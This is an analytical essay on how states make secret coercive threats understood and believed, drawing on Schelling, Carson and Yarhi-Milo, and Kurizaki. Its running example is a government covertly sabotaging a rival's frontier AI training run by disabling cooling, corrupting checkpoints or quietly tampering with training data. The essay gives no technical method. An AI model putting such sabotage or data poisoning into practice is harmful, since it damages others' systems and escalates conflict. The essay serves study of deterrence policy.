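# How states make secret coercive threats understood and believed

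## What must a secret threat tell its target?

Coercion is the use of threats or limited harm to make another party choose what the coercer wants. Governments often coerce one another openly, by issuing an ultimatum or sending a fleet to sea. They also make threats in secret, through private messages or by causing damage that they never admit to, and scholars have only fairly recently begun to study how an unadmitted act can convey a threat. Secrecy may spare the sender (the government making the threat) blame and retaliation, and it may let the target give way without humiliation, but it also makes the threat easy to miss.

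Suppose a foreign government wants to end a frontier training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce one of the most capable AI models. It secretly disables the data centre's cooling system or corrupts the saved copies of the half-trained model, and the run stops. No one claims responsibility. Large computing projects also break down for ordinary reasons, so the engineers will probably look for a bad pump or a bad line of code before they look for an enemy. If they find such a fault, they will fix it and start again.

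Before the fault can coerce anybody, the target has to learn:

1. that somebody caused it on purpose;
2. which government did so;
3. what has to stop (this run, every run above some size, work on one particular capability);
4. by when;
5. what will follow if the work goes on;
6. what will follow, or will not, if it stops.

Forensic work on the machines might uncover sabotage and, with luck, point to a culprit. It will not reveal a deadline or how large a model the sender will tolerate. The sender has to communicate these terms in words or through conduct that the target can interpret. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, faces the same problem.

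### Delay and coercion

The list follows from the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion in "The Diplomacy of Violence," the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A government can use brute force to take or destroy what it wants without the victim's cooperation, but coercion requires the victim to do something, even if only to stop. The expectation of further damage therefore matters more than the damage already done, and the victim must be able to avoid further damage by giving way. So the victim has to know what the coercer wants, and may need some assurance about what the coercer does not want. Coercion also requires a possible bargain. A clear message will not help if the victim believes that stopping would hurt it more than any sabotage could.

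Sabotage can fall on either side of this line. A sender that only wants delay measures success by the weeks lost, and has good reason to pass the fault off as an accident so that it can cause another. A sender that wants to change the target's decision fails if the engineers repair the damage and carry on. The damage may be the same in both cases. Schelling remarked that the difference lies as often in the intent as in the instrument, but the target cannot see the intent. Leaders who detect the sabotage could therefore reasonably take it for an attempt at delay and respond with guards and backups.

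The message also has to reach whoever can end the run, because the same harm can affect people differently. In Schelling's account of the 1940 raids on London, the bombs were pure violence to the people under them, but to Churchill they were a cause of inefficiency, because they made people late for work or afraid to go. Similarly, a company whose hardware keeps failing might get scared and want to stop, while its government might see only a delay and order it to continue.

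### Why compellence needs a more exact message

There are two kinds of coercive threat. Deterrence aims to keep an adversary from acting. Compellence, a term Schelling proposed in the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, aims to make an adversary act or stop acting. The two differ largely in timing and initiative. A driver who parks across a road deters others by leaving them to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone has to drive at it so fast that only the parked driver can prevent a crash.

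Deterrent threats are partly self-explanatory. A tripwire marks the ground it protects, and nobody needs to set a date because the threat takes effect whenever someone crosses. A state making a compellent threat has to specify more. It must set a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can simply wait. If the demand is to stop a training run, the deadline must fall before the run finishes. The state must also say how much compliance is enough. As Schelling put it, "stop where you are" is simple, while "go back" raises the question of how far.

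A demand to halt a training run already under way falls somewhere between deterrence and compellence. Schelling thought that getting an opponent to stop something he is already doing partly resembles compellence, because the opponent must change course and the coercer may have to move first. If the activity is discrete, however, the coercer may not have to specify how much of it must stop. The demand can be for no U-2 spy flights at all, for example, but even a demand for no support for insurgents is unclear, because such support is ill defined and hard to observe. A demand to stop one named training run resembles the demand about flights, while a demand to stop "frontier AI development" is much more like the one about insurgents, because a company could shut down the big run, continue with smaller experiments, and argue that it had complied.

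It is also harder for a compeller to give convincing assurances. A deterrer shows that he keeps his side of the bargain every day that the other party stays back and he holds his fire, but a compeller who demands a retreat of one mile has no such record to show that he won't then demand a second. The target in the example would want to know whether ending this run settles the matter or whether the next fault will hit its chip factories. Because the halt has to last, the sender also needs either a pledge it can enforce or the ability to do the damage again, which it may lose once the defenders find out how it got in.

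Private messages can convey most of what a target needs to know. Burr and Kimball (2015) describe warnings that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger sent to North Vietnam in 1969. North Vietnam had to respond positively to American negotiating demands by 1 November or face "measures of great consequence and force". The warnings included a demand, a deadline and a penalty, though the penalty was vague.

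Privacy also lets the target yield without appearing to, which is probably the best argument for making a compellent threat in secret. Schelling observed that a government yields to compellence conspicuously, whereas one that yields to deterrence can always claim that it never meant to act. If the United States had left its base at Guantanamo when Castro turned off the water, everyone would have seen submission. If an earthquake had dried up the same supply, the Americans might have left without seeming to submit. Schelling therefore saw a reason to sometimes communicate demands "more privately and noncommittally". An unexplained fault gives the target's leaders a similar excuse. They can announce technical trouble and let the run lapse, provided they know that the fault was deliberate.

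### Covert and clandestine

What a target can know depends on what the sender has hidden. In a covert action, outsiders can see the effects but cannot identify the sponsor. In a clandestine operation, the sponsor tries to conceal the effects as well. Warner (2019), in *A Matter of Trust*, an essay in the CIA's journal, finds this distinction implicit in American law, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad without the government's role being "apparent or acknowledged publicly". Military doctrine draws a similar distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022), clandestine operations in that doctrine typically conceal the activity, while covert ones conceal the sponsor's identity or allow it to deny involvement.

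Slowly tampering with training data so that a model turns out a little worse than its makers had hoped, without anyone ever noticing, would be clandestine. It might hold a rival back very effectively, but it could not coerce anyone. The stopped training run is covert, and it can coerce if the target finds out enough about what was behind it. The American definition of covert action depends on public acknowledgement, so an operation would not obviously stop being covert if the state privately told the target about it.

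Warner describes clandestine diplomacy as a natural partner for covert action. The scholar Len Scott used the term for secret, deniable talks between adversaries, often through intelligence officers. Warner also argues that covert action mainly needs secrecy until the mission is accomplished. For a coercive operation that point comes late, because the machines stop on the first day but the sender wants them to stay off. The sender may have to tell the target's leaders almost at once while keeping the secret from the public until the mission is accomplished.

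### Being understood and being believed

*Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo 2017) separates the intelligibility of a secret signal from its credibility. A signal is intelligible if the receiver understands the basic message, and credible if the receiver believes it. A threat can have either quality without the other.

Libya in 2011 is an example of a threat that was understood but not believed. Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* argues that American signals to Muammar Qaddafi were, if anything, too clear. President Obama had said publicly that he would send no ground troops, so Qaddafi could expect some bombing and still conclude, correctly, that the United States would not fight the long ground war that might have forced him to concede.

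In early 1965, by contrast, Hanoi had no reason to doubt that the United States would bomb North Vietnam, because it was already doing so. Critics in the press asked how the North Vietnamese could comply when President Johnson had not made clear what he wanted. Schelling, writing soon afterwards, allowed that Johnson might have been explicit in private, but also that the administration might not have known which forms of North Vietnamese help to the insurgents mattered most. The second possibility is more troubling for any sender, because better channels will not clarify a demand that the sender has not worked out.

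The target must believe in the sender's resolve, which Carson and Yarhi-Milo define as "determination to stand firm to protect one's interest" (quoted in O'Rourke 2017, *Article Review 76*). Declaring resolve proves little, since a bluffer would declare it too. The usual remedy is a costly signal, an act that a government without resolve would be unwilling to imitate. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of sending one. Leaders sink costs when they spend money in advance, for example by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens next. They tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. Fearon's main example of hand-tying is the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down in public.

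Simplified arithmetic shows how sunk costs and tied hands differ, though Fearon's own models are full games. A bluffer, meaning a government that would never carry out its threat, gains *b* if the target yields, which happens with probability *p*. A sunk cost *c* makes the bluff unprofitable when *c* > *pb*. A resolved government has more at stake and so a larger gain *B*, and it will still accept the sunk cost as long as *pB* > *c*. With tied hands, the bluffer loses *a* only if the target refuses and the bluffer backs down, so bluffing loses on average when (1 − *p*)*a* > *pb*. A government that will carry out its threat never loses *a*, because it doesn't back down.

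Few actual signals only sink costs or only tie hands. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) points out that mobilisation does both, because it costs money and also improves the chance of winning a war. In Slantchev's model, unlike those with only one mechanism, bluffing can occur in equilibrium. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost, which are instalments that the sender is committed to paying in future and outlays that it can recoup if it carries out the threat. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds improved credibility when the costs were high, but only the recoverable kind did so when they were low. There is some evidence that politicians also respond to such signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon) reports a survey experiment in which both of Fearon's types affected Israeli Knesset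 members' judgments of resolve.

Secrecy weakens each type of signal differently. A leader who denies any part in the fault has made no public promise to break, so *a*, the political penalty for backing down, may be close to zero. The sender still incurs sunk costs in secret, but they can only impress a target that knows about them. The sender may have spent two years getting into the data centre's control systems, while the target sees only a broken pump.

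### The audiences

A sender wants some people to get the message and others not to. In the example, it must reach the target's leaders, and perhaps the managers of the company doing the training. The sender may want to keep it from its own public, which could object to the sabotage or call for more of it, and from the target's public, which could demand revenge. It may also want to keep it from other states, because a government that appears to respect international law finds allies more easily. The target may help to keep the secret. Warner cites Austin Carson's work on Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where outside powers fought covertly and each side knew what the other was doing but chose not to publicise it, which eased the pressure from hawks at home.

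A state can also address several audiences with a single act. Hänni's *Intelligence and strategic communication* sorts covert signals by whether they are meant for the sponsor's own officials, its rivals and allies, or the wider public. The KGB killed defectors mainly to warn its own officers. Israel's Mossad was addressing both the world and the war criminals still in hiding when it killed Herberts Cukurs, a Latvian Nazi collaborator, in 1965 and left a written verdict with his body.

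The main difficulty is that methods that hide the sender from some audiences can also hide the message from the target. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2026) models a government that takes a public action so that observers will credit that action with a result the government obtained secretly. A sender that announced new export controls on chips in the week of the fault might satisfy its own voters in this way, but it might equally persuade the target that the controls were the sender's whole policy and that the pump had simply failed. Governments also have many reasons to act secretly that involve no message, such as surprise or lower costs, and O'Rourke asks how a target can know that a covert act is a signal at all.

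In October 1969 the Nixon administration put American nuclear forces on alert for two weeks without announcing it. The administration did not tell even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the alert was for, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. The CIA reported no sign of acute concern in Moscow. State Department historians, with full access to the classified record, have not been able to determine whether Nixon wanted the Soviets to press Hanoi into negotiating, which would be compellence, or wanted to keep them from attacking China, which would be deterrence. The Soviet leaders had far less information than the historians did.

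## How can a target read a message in an operation nobody admits?

Anyone in Moscow who noticed the 1969 alert had only the behaviour of American forces to go on. Carson and Yarhi-Milo think governments can often understand one another's covert actions, because rivals usually see these actions, see them in a setting closed to the public, and share conventions for interpreting them. By their account, earlier research treated covert action as uniquely uninformative, something governments do instead of signalling, so most scholars would have expected Moscow to have too little to go on.

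### The backstage

The sponsor of a covert action can hide it much more successfully from the public than from the people closest to the operation. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that the sponsor's local allies and strategic adversaries tend to observe it. The allies see it because they receive the weapons. The adversaries have intelligence services that look for foreign involvement, and the operation often targets their own clients. In Hänni's summary of the argument, the sponsor can exploit this partial visibility to send a message.

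The American and Soviet governments knew far more about the air war over Korea than their publics did. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019) describes memos from late 1951 and early 1952 in which American intelligence concluded that the United Nations forces and the Soviet Union were fighting a "de facto air war". The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved and that they had more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Both governments kept quiet about it, and the American documents stayed classified for about half a century.

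Carson and Yarhi-Milo call the place where such knowledge circulates the "backstage" of international politics. The term comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre in which performers hide whatever doesn't fit their roles. In E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), an interview, Carson describes the rival government as a co-star who can go backstage and the domestic public as an audience that usually can't. In principle, a sponsor can therefore address the rival alone. Writing in 2017 for the political science commentary site Good Authority, Carson compared designing such a message to making a dog whistle that only the target can hear.

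A target that sees an operation must still interpret it, and it relies largely on shared conventions to do so. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, quoted by O'Rourke, argue that states share "a basic communicative grammar" for covert activity. This grammar depends on what they call "salient, qualitative thresholds" (quoted in Manley 2022, *Cyber in the Shadows*). These are differences in kind that both sides notice without negotiating them, such as the difference between sending money and sending weapons, or between operating inside one country and crossing its border. In Afghanistan, the CIA at first gave the rebels mostly Soviet-pattern weapons that could have come from anywhere. When it began sending American Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in 1986, Moscow could tell that Washington had crossed a threshold, whereas more of the same weapons would have been much harder to interpret.

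A target can learn from the kind, place and size of an operation, mostly by comparing them with what the sponsor was doing before. Carson and Yarhi-Milo tested this theory on declassified records of Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. They found that both the rival superpower and the local partners noticed the covert aid and drew conclusions about the sponsor's resolve.

### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

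Carson (2018) found in *Secret Wars* that when a state covertly intervenes in another country's war, other major powers almost always detect it, but often keep the discovery to themselves. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Misperceptions of Covert Action*, Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich found much the same for covert operations more generally, with rivals often well aware of each other's operations and tacitly agreeing not to publicise them.

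When a state intervenes covertly, its rival can infer that the state wants to keep the war limited, as Shulsky (2019) explains in *Secret Wars*, a review of Carson's book. Secrecy is evidence of this because it may require a smaller force and clumsier logistics, and it denies the intervener public credit for standing by its allies. A rival that discovers the intervention but passes up the propaganda victory of exposing it shows the same wish. Carson examined 16 interventions in four wars, from the Spanish Civil War to the Soviet war in Afghanistan. By John Schuessler's count in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), the theory was right about both the outcome and the process in 12 of them.

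This helps a coercer somewhat, because a target that uncovers sabotage may well keep quiet about it. But the best-documented convention of covert conflict means something close to "let's not make this worse". Carson, as Winter-Levy quotes him, describes covert intervention as a blend of "moderate resolve and moderate restraint". If the target in the AI example applied that convention to its stopped training run, it would conclude that the sender cared about the run but was anxious to avoid a fight.

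The finding may not apply well to sabotage. Soviet pilots had to fly where American pilots could see them, but someone who corrupts the saved copies of a model can stay out of sight. The archives may also exaggerate how often rivals detect covert operations. Dan Reiter, another contributor to Goddard's roundtable, points out that governments that want secrecy during an operation often conceal or destroy the records afterwards, so the best-hidden operations are probably missing from the sample. Carson limits his theory to sustained covert campaigns in wars that might escalate. He told E-International Relations that other considerations often explain secrecy in peacetime covert action and isolated raids.

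Schuessler also argues that this secrecy depended on the stakes. The great powers in Carson's cases cared enough to intervene but could accept losing, so they were willing to fight in secret and protect each other's secrets. He doubts that the United States and China would show the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. A government that expected frontier AI to decide the balance of power might see the stakes of a sabotaged training run as similarly high.

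### Where do the conventions come from?

Reiter mainly objects that Carson takes the conventions for granted. China sent enormous numbers of regular army units into Korea and called them "volunteers", and the label mattered even though nobody believed it. Reiter asks why "the fig leaf of public denial" should matter when everyone knows what is going on. Goddard, introducing the roundtable, concludes that Carson does not explore in the book why such conventions exist.

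Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, distinguish uncertainty, which concerns how confidently anyone can identify the attacker, from deniability, which concerns whether the attacker has arranged matters so that it can refuse to accept responsibility. Hardly anyone doubted where the unmarked soldiers in Ukraine had come from, but Russia could still deny having sent them. Such denials seem to change how people respond. *Denying the Obvious* compared reactions to actions that were covert in name only with reactions to openly acknowledged attacks and found that denials had a significant effect, though earlier work by Pischedda and Cheon had not found one.

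None of this explains how states came to agree on what counts as a fig leaf. In the interview, Carson says that leaders saw in the First World War how easily a regional war could spread, and that covert intervention and mutual silence emerged as a way to contain it. In his reply to the reviewers, he suggests that experiments in social psychology might provide the rest of the explanation.

The gap in the theory matters most when a sender tries something new. If governments learned the conventions over decades of fighting one another in third countries, they may have none for a type of operation they have never experienced. Erica Borghard and Jacquelyn Schneider, also writing for Good Authority, point out that governments do not yet agree on what counts as a cyberattack, let alone on which cyberattacks are escalatory. There is also no public history of states sabotaging each other's training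 runs, so a target has no public precedent for judging whether a ruined cooling system is a mild rebuke or a grave one.

The meaning of even an established convention depends on who is using it. Carson guessed in 2019 that an increase in covert aid to Saudi operations in Yemen could have a wide range of meanings under President Trump and far fewer under George W. Bush or Obama.

### What a target can learn from the act alone

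A target that detects sabotage and identifies the sender learns that the sender cares about the project, could reach it, and accepted some risk of exposure and retaliation. The choice of target may also reveal what the sender objects to. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria and then stayed silent for over a decade. Syria could tell from the target alone that Israel objected to the reactor. Carson thinks the strike showed that Israel would run a significantly higher risk of war to stop suspected proliferation, while the secrecy made it easier for Syria to react cautiously. But because the strike destroyed the site, Syria had little left to concede except not building another.

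Other covert acts frighten people but communicate little else. When the Mossad fatally poisoned the Palestinian militant leader Wadi Haddad in 1978, its counterterrorism chief, Shimshon Yitzhaki, valued the way stories of such suffering spread to other militants. According to Hänni, he thought the stories caused terror, disrupted judgement and led people into mistakes. Those mistakes are useful to the militants' enemies, but the militants still haven't learned what they could do to be safe.

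A single fault in a data centre reveals none of the sender's terms and leaves its next move unclear. O'Rourke finds that Carson and Yarhi-Milo's case studies at times feel circular, because a covert intervention seems mainly to convey that the state was willing to intervene covertly. She asks whether a state could use one to show resolve to take some other kind of action. A government could hardly threaten open strikes on chip factories, for example, by breaking a pump.

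Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining suggests a way to convey a little more. In tacit bargaining, parties who cannot or will not talk try to coordinate by watching each other's conduct and guessing what the other will expect. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they could not contact each other. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. People can coordinate without talking when one answer stands out. Schelling applied this point to limits in war. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, but "some gas" would raise questions about how much, where and against whom.

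A sender could use three features of the sabotage in this way:

- **Choice of target.** If the sender disables the largest run and leaves the smaller ones in the next building alone, the engineers may notice that size is what they have in common with earlier victims.
- **Timing.** A fault that occurs each time a run passes a certain number of chips suggests a limit. A fault that occurs the day after a diplomatic meeting might suggest who is behind it.
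- **A sudden stop.** If the faults cease when the run ceases and return when it restarts, the target can learn that its own conduct controls the harm.

The sudden stop would be the most useful to a coercer. But a pattern needs several repetitions, and each one gives the defenders another chance to find out how the coercer got in. A training run that lasts a few weeks might end before anyone saw the pattern. A stop is also ambiguous, because the faults end whether the coercer is satisfied or has lost its access.

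Tacit bargaining suits some demands much better than others. The demand "no run at all" stands out, as "no gas" does. A target would find it nearly impossible to guess a limit on model size that the sender had invented, but might recognise one already in both countries' laws. Faults at shortening intervals might convey a deadline by looking like a countdown, but few governments would want to rely on that.

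### How would the target know that it was a message?

O'Rourke's more basic question of how a target would know to look for a message is still open. Shulsky adds that, besides the ordinary reasons for secrecy, a state may want to put an adversary off its guard before a larger attack or keep up a peaceful image in its propaganda. Carson and Yarhi-Milo concede that not every covert action is a signal and that states generally have practical reasons for secrecy as well.

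Their theory withstands the objection quite well when applied to resolve. A rival can learn how much a government cares about Angola from the weapons it ships there, even if nobody in that government thought of the shipment as a message. A demand, however, exists only if somebody is making it. A target that correctly infers resolve from the sabotage but never suspects a demand will conclude that it has a determined enemy and strengthen its defenses. The theory was built to explain how covert action conveys resolve, and it explains much less about how targets recognize demands.

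Evidence helps the target judge a saboteur's motive only if it is more likely under one motive than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target's analysts have established sabotage and think it four times as likely that the saboteur wanted only delay as that it wanted to coerce. They then find a forged maintenance login. Either kind of saboteur would have needed one, so the odds stay at four to one. Next, the target receives a private message describing the forged login. A saboteur who wanted only delay might send such a message one time in fifty, and a coercer nine times in ten. The message is therefore 45 times as likely under coercion, and the odds become about eleven to one in favour of coercion. Better forensic work would not have had this effect, because it would mostly have found more things that both kinds of saboteur do.

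Borghard and Schneider similarly consider cyber operations poor signals on their own but more promising when a government pairs them with private statements.

### Reading the stopped run

The leaders in the running example would choose among at least six explanations, each with its own evidence and leading to a different response.

| What the target thinks happened | Evidence that would favour it | What the target would probably do |
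|---|---|---|
| Accident | Engineers reproduce the fault; similar equipment has failed elsewhere; the access logs look normal | Repair the fault and restart |
| Spying gone wrong | The intruder's software was built to copy files, and the crash came from a clumsy error in it | Expel the intruder, tighten security and restart |
| Sabotage by another state | The tools resemble those of a third country that has its own quarrel with the target | Accuse or punish the wrong government while the real sender waits |
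| Sabotage for delay | The saboteur disguised the fault as wear; more faults follow whatever the target does; nobody makes contact | Add guards and backups, and perhaps move the run |
| Preparation for war | Intruders also turn up in power grids and military networks; the rival's forces are moving | Put forces on alert and perhaps strike first |
| Coercion | A private message shows inside knowledge of the fault; the faults stop when the run stops | Weigh the demand, and perhaps bargain |

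Several of these explanations could be true at once, since the access that lets a spy copy a model could also let a saboteur destroy it. The sender's own precautions push the target towards the wrong explanations. A careful disguise makes the operation look more like an accident, and borrowed tools make it look more like the work of a third country. If the sender drops the disguise and shows how many systems it can reach, it may appear to be preparing for war.

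There is little evidence on how real targets would choose. Borghard and Schneider report that in national security war games, players often try to send signals through cyber operations, but the intended targets either miss them or dismiss them as incidental. That would correspond to the upper rows of the table. Sukin and Hedgecock ran survey experiments asking cadets at the US Military Academy how they would respond to attacks that the attacker could or could not easily deny. The cadets were more inclined to escalate after a deniable attack, but they preferred less intense responses than they did after one that was hard to deny. Leaders may react differently from cadets, but if they react similarly, a sender should expect limited retaliation more often than a careful search for hidden terms.

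### Cuba, 1961–62

Operation Mongoose was a secret American campaign of sabotage, infiltration and propaganda against Cuba. President Kennedy authorised it in November 1961, seven months after an invasion by CIA-trained exiles failed at the Bay of Pigs. The United States put the island under heavy pressure without telling the Cuban government how to make the pressure stop.

The planners had no terms to offer Castro. Edward Lansdale, who directed the operation, stated its objective in a programme review of January 1962 as helping Cubans overthrow the communist regime from within. A month later he drew up a timetable that ended with a new government in October. Castro could not have satisfied that objective by changing a policy. His government had already explored a bargain. In August 1961 Che Guevara told Richard Goodwin, one of Kennedy's aides, that Cuba could pay for confiscated American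 property through trade and agree to make no political alliance with the East. Goodwin recorded the conversation in a memorandum for the president, but the administration did not take up the offer.

Havana and Moscow therefore had to interpret the raids from their context, which pointed to another invasion. Observers had drawn correct conclusions from context before. Joseph and Malis recount that the *New York Times* began to report speculation about a CIA-trained invasion force shortly after Eisenhower's public break with Cuba. In the first months of 1962 the United States secured Cuba's suspension from the Organization of American States, tightened its embargo and practised amphibious landings in the Caribbean. Castro and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both said later that they had expected an attack. Khrushchev said this was one reason he sent nuclear missiles to the island that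 year, though historians disagree about how much it mattered to him compared with the American lead in nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, insisted at a conference in Moscow in 1989 that the administration had not intended to invade, but said that in the Cubans' position he would have expected an invasion too.

In the table's terms, Cuba and the Soviet Union identified the right sender and believed it was serious, but they interpreted the pressure as preparation for war. The pressure helped bring Soviet missiles to Cuba, which Washington very much wanted to avoid.

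Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of 28 October 1962 shows how he reasoned about one unacknowledged attack. Exiles had shelled Havana from the sea that August. Khrushchev allowed that they might have been irresponsible émigrés, as people said, but asked who had armed them and how their vessel could have gone unnoticed in a sea full of American ships. His inference was sensible, but it may have overstated Washington's role. Although the exile group received CIA money, it seems to have planned this raid itself. As Sukin and Hedgecock describe, an outsider may know who sponsors a proxy and still be unable to tell how much of what it does the sponsor ordered.

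## Why would a government believe a threat made only in private?

A private message can state the terms that sabotage leaves out, but any government can write one. Suppose that the day after the cooling system fails, the target's leaders receive a note in which a foreign government takes responsibility and threatens worse if the run restarts. A detail that only the saboteur could know might convince them that the sender did it. They would still have to guess whether the sender means to strike again, because a government that didn't would gain just as much from writing the same note.

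### Why private words look cheap

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself hurt the sender or change anyone's options. Under audience-cost theory, private threats are cheap talk, unlike public ones, because a leader can drop them without anyone at home knowing. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) derive a ranking from this reasoning, with public statements the most credible, military actions level with them or slightly below, and private statements last.

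Private threats are hard to believe because the two governments' interests conflict. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, cheap talk conveys no information, because the receiver would lose by believing whatever the sender wanted it to believe. Talk becomes informative as interests begin to overlap. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives the example of an employer with a well-paid job for an experienced applicant and a badly paid one for a novice. The employer can't check anyone's story, so every applicant will claim experience. But if the well-paid job is flying an aeroplane, a novice who lies about his flying hours may end up in a crash, so the employer has some reason to believe an applicant who claims experience.

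Rival governments usually share at least a wish to avoid war. Scholars who defend private threats have mostly looked for a reason why a government unwilling to carry out a threat would not want the target to believe it. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, instead asked how much the target needs to believe the threat.

### The price of giving in

In Kurizaki's model, both governments have domestic audiences, and the target's audience punishes its leaders for capitulating. Secrecy protects those leaders from punishment, so a private threat may be less credible than a public one but just as effective, because the leaders need less persuading to concede when it does them less political harm at home.

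An example with invented numbers illustrates the logic, though it is simpler than Kurizaki's equilibrium, in which each side also anticipates the other's strategy. Suppose the target would lose 40 by halting the training run and 100 if the threat were carried out, and that conceding in public would add a loss of 30 from humiliation. If the target thinks the sender will carry out the threat with probability *p*, its expected loss from refusing is 100*p*. It should give in to a private threat when *p* is above 0.4, and to a public one only when *p* is above 0.7.

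| | Cost of giving in | Belief needed | Belief in this case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private threat | 40 | above 40% | 50% | Target halts |
| Public threat | 40 + 30 = 70 | above 70% | 65% | Target refuses |

Going public made the sender's threat 15 percentage points more believable, but the sender lost the concession. Going public would have been the better choice if the target had thought the private threat 30 per cent likely to be carried out and the public one 75 per cent likely.

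Privacy matters most when the threatened harm is modest. If the harm were 60 instead of 100, a public threat could never succeed, because even a target certain of the harm would rather lose 60 than lose 70 by complying. A private threat would still work if the target thought the harm more than two-thirds likely. A threat of sabotage rather than war is probably closer to the lower-harm case.

Kurizaki's argument holds only if the target's leaders fear humiliation enough for secrecy to make a difference, and expect the secret to last. If they see one chance in three of a leak, the expected humiliation is 10, and the probability of attack they must believe in before yielding to a private threat rises from 40 to 50 per cent. A sender with a habit of briefing journalists would therefore lose much of the advantage of privacy. Privacy also doesn't raise *p*. In Trager's summary of the argument,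 private threats don't make the target think an attack more likely, but the target doesn't put the chance at zero either. The argument therefore depends on the threat having some credibility already, which has to come from the sender's known interests and capabilities or from something else it has done.

Kurizaki's example is the dispute between the United States and Britain over the border between Alaska and Canada. In 1903 the two governments sent it to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one Englishman. President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know through private letters that he would draw the border himself if the tribunal failed to agree. The English member, Lord Alverstone, voted with the Americans. The British government could present the result as a court's finding, though Canadians were furious and the two Canadian members refused to sign.

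### A reputation for honesty

*The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) tries to explain how private words could make a target more likely to believe a threat. It models diplomacy as cheap talk in an indefinitely repeated game between the same states, which care more about some disputes than others. A state that is honest about its resolve can still communicate it in the next dispute, but one caught bluffing communicates less effectively for a while and is less likely to get what it wants.

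The risk to a government's reputation penalizes a private bluff somewhat as audience costs penalize a public one. In the earlier arithmetic, a bluffer gained *b* if the target yielded, with probability *p*, and lost *a* at home if it had to back down. A government that made its threat in secret loses nothing at home, but it may lose a reputation worth *R* in later bargaining. Bluffing then loses on average when (1 − *p*)*R* > *pb*. For that to hold, the reputation must be worth more than the concession if the target would yield half the time, and more than four times the concession if it would yield four times out of five.

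Concern for its reputation restrains a government from bluffing when it expects many more disputes with the same rival and doesn't regard the present one as decisive. It restrains a government much less if that government thinks whoever first trains a particular model will dominate the rest of the century. Such a government would willingly sacrifice its reputation for honesty to stop one training run, and a target that knows this should give its threats less credence.

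The target must also be able to catch a bluff. When a government threatens to bomb a factory by Friday and no bombers come, everyone involved can see that it was bluffing or changed its mind. Covert threats are harder to check. If the target restarts its run and nothing fails, the sender may have been bluffing, or it may have tried and found that the engineers had blocked its access. A technical failure could therefore give an honest sender a reputation for bluffing, and bluffers could claim one as an excuse.

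Scholars also disagree about whether governments pay much attention to such reputations. Trager thinks the historical record shows that they do, but notes that Jonathan Mercer, Daryl Press and others doubt it. He credits Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith with showing that elections can strengthen the restraint on bluffing, since voters have reason to remove a leader whom other countries no longer believe. But voters can hardly punish a bluff they never hear about, so elections would add little restraint if the threat stayed secret.

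### The risk of a breach

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be contrary to its interests. It sent this answer through diplomatic channels, so German voters and newspapers could not hold the government to it, and it moved no troops. The wording was so noncommittal that Germany could have stood aside later without contradicting its answer. Russia nevertheless expected Germany to support Austria from then on, and the Russian diplomat Kartsov wrote that the idea of declaring war on Austria "was abandoned" because of Bismarck's warning.

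Trager explains the Russian reaction by what Germany stood to lose. Besides complying or refusing, a state that receives a threat can look for new allies, build up its forces, strike first or make trouble elsewhere. Germany therefore risked turning a friendly neighbour hostile just by making its threat understood. It would not have taken that risk if it cared little about Austria, so the threat gave the Russians some evidence that it did care.

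The signal is still technically costless, because any loss to the sender comes from the receiver's reaction. A sender that burns $100 to make a point has sent a costly signal, but one that sends a free message and then has $100 taken from it by the receiver has not. The risk of such a reaction can deter lying just as strongly as a costly signal would, and it works equally well in private.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a threat succeeds half the time, and that the other half of the time the target breaks off cooperation and arms itself, leaving the sender worse off by 30. A government that values the concession at 20 can expect to gain 10 and lose 15, so it keeps quiet. A government that values the concession at 100 can expect to gain 50 and lose 15, so it makes the threat. A target that receives a threat can therefore infer that the sender probably values the concession highly.

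This mechanism works only if the sender has a relationship with the target that the threat could damage. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager accepts that between bitter adversaries, a threat that carries no direct penalty for the sender sometimes cannot change anyone's mind. A sender that already trades nothing with the target, shares no institutions with it and expects no favours loses little by sending one more threat. The mechanism suits rivals that still do a lot of business together, such as the United States and China.

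The reaction to a threat may also change what the sender wants. Trager credits Robert Jervis with the idea that if one state professes hostility and the other responds in kind, the first may gain an interest in hostile acts it hadn't planned. Similarly, if a state bluffed about sabotage and the target retaliated, the state's leaders might feel obliged to carry it out.

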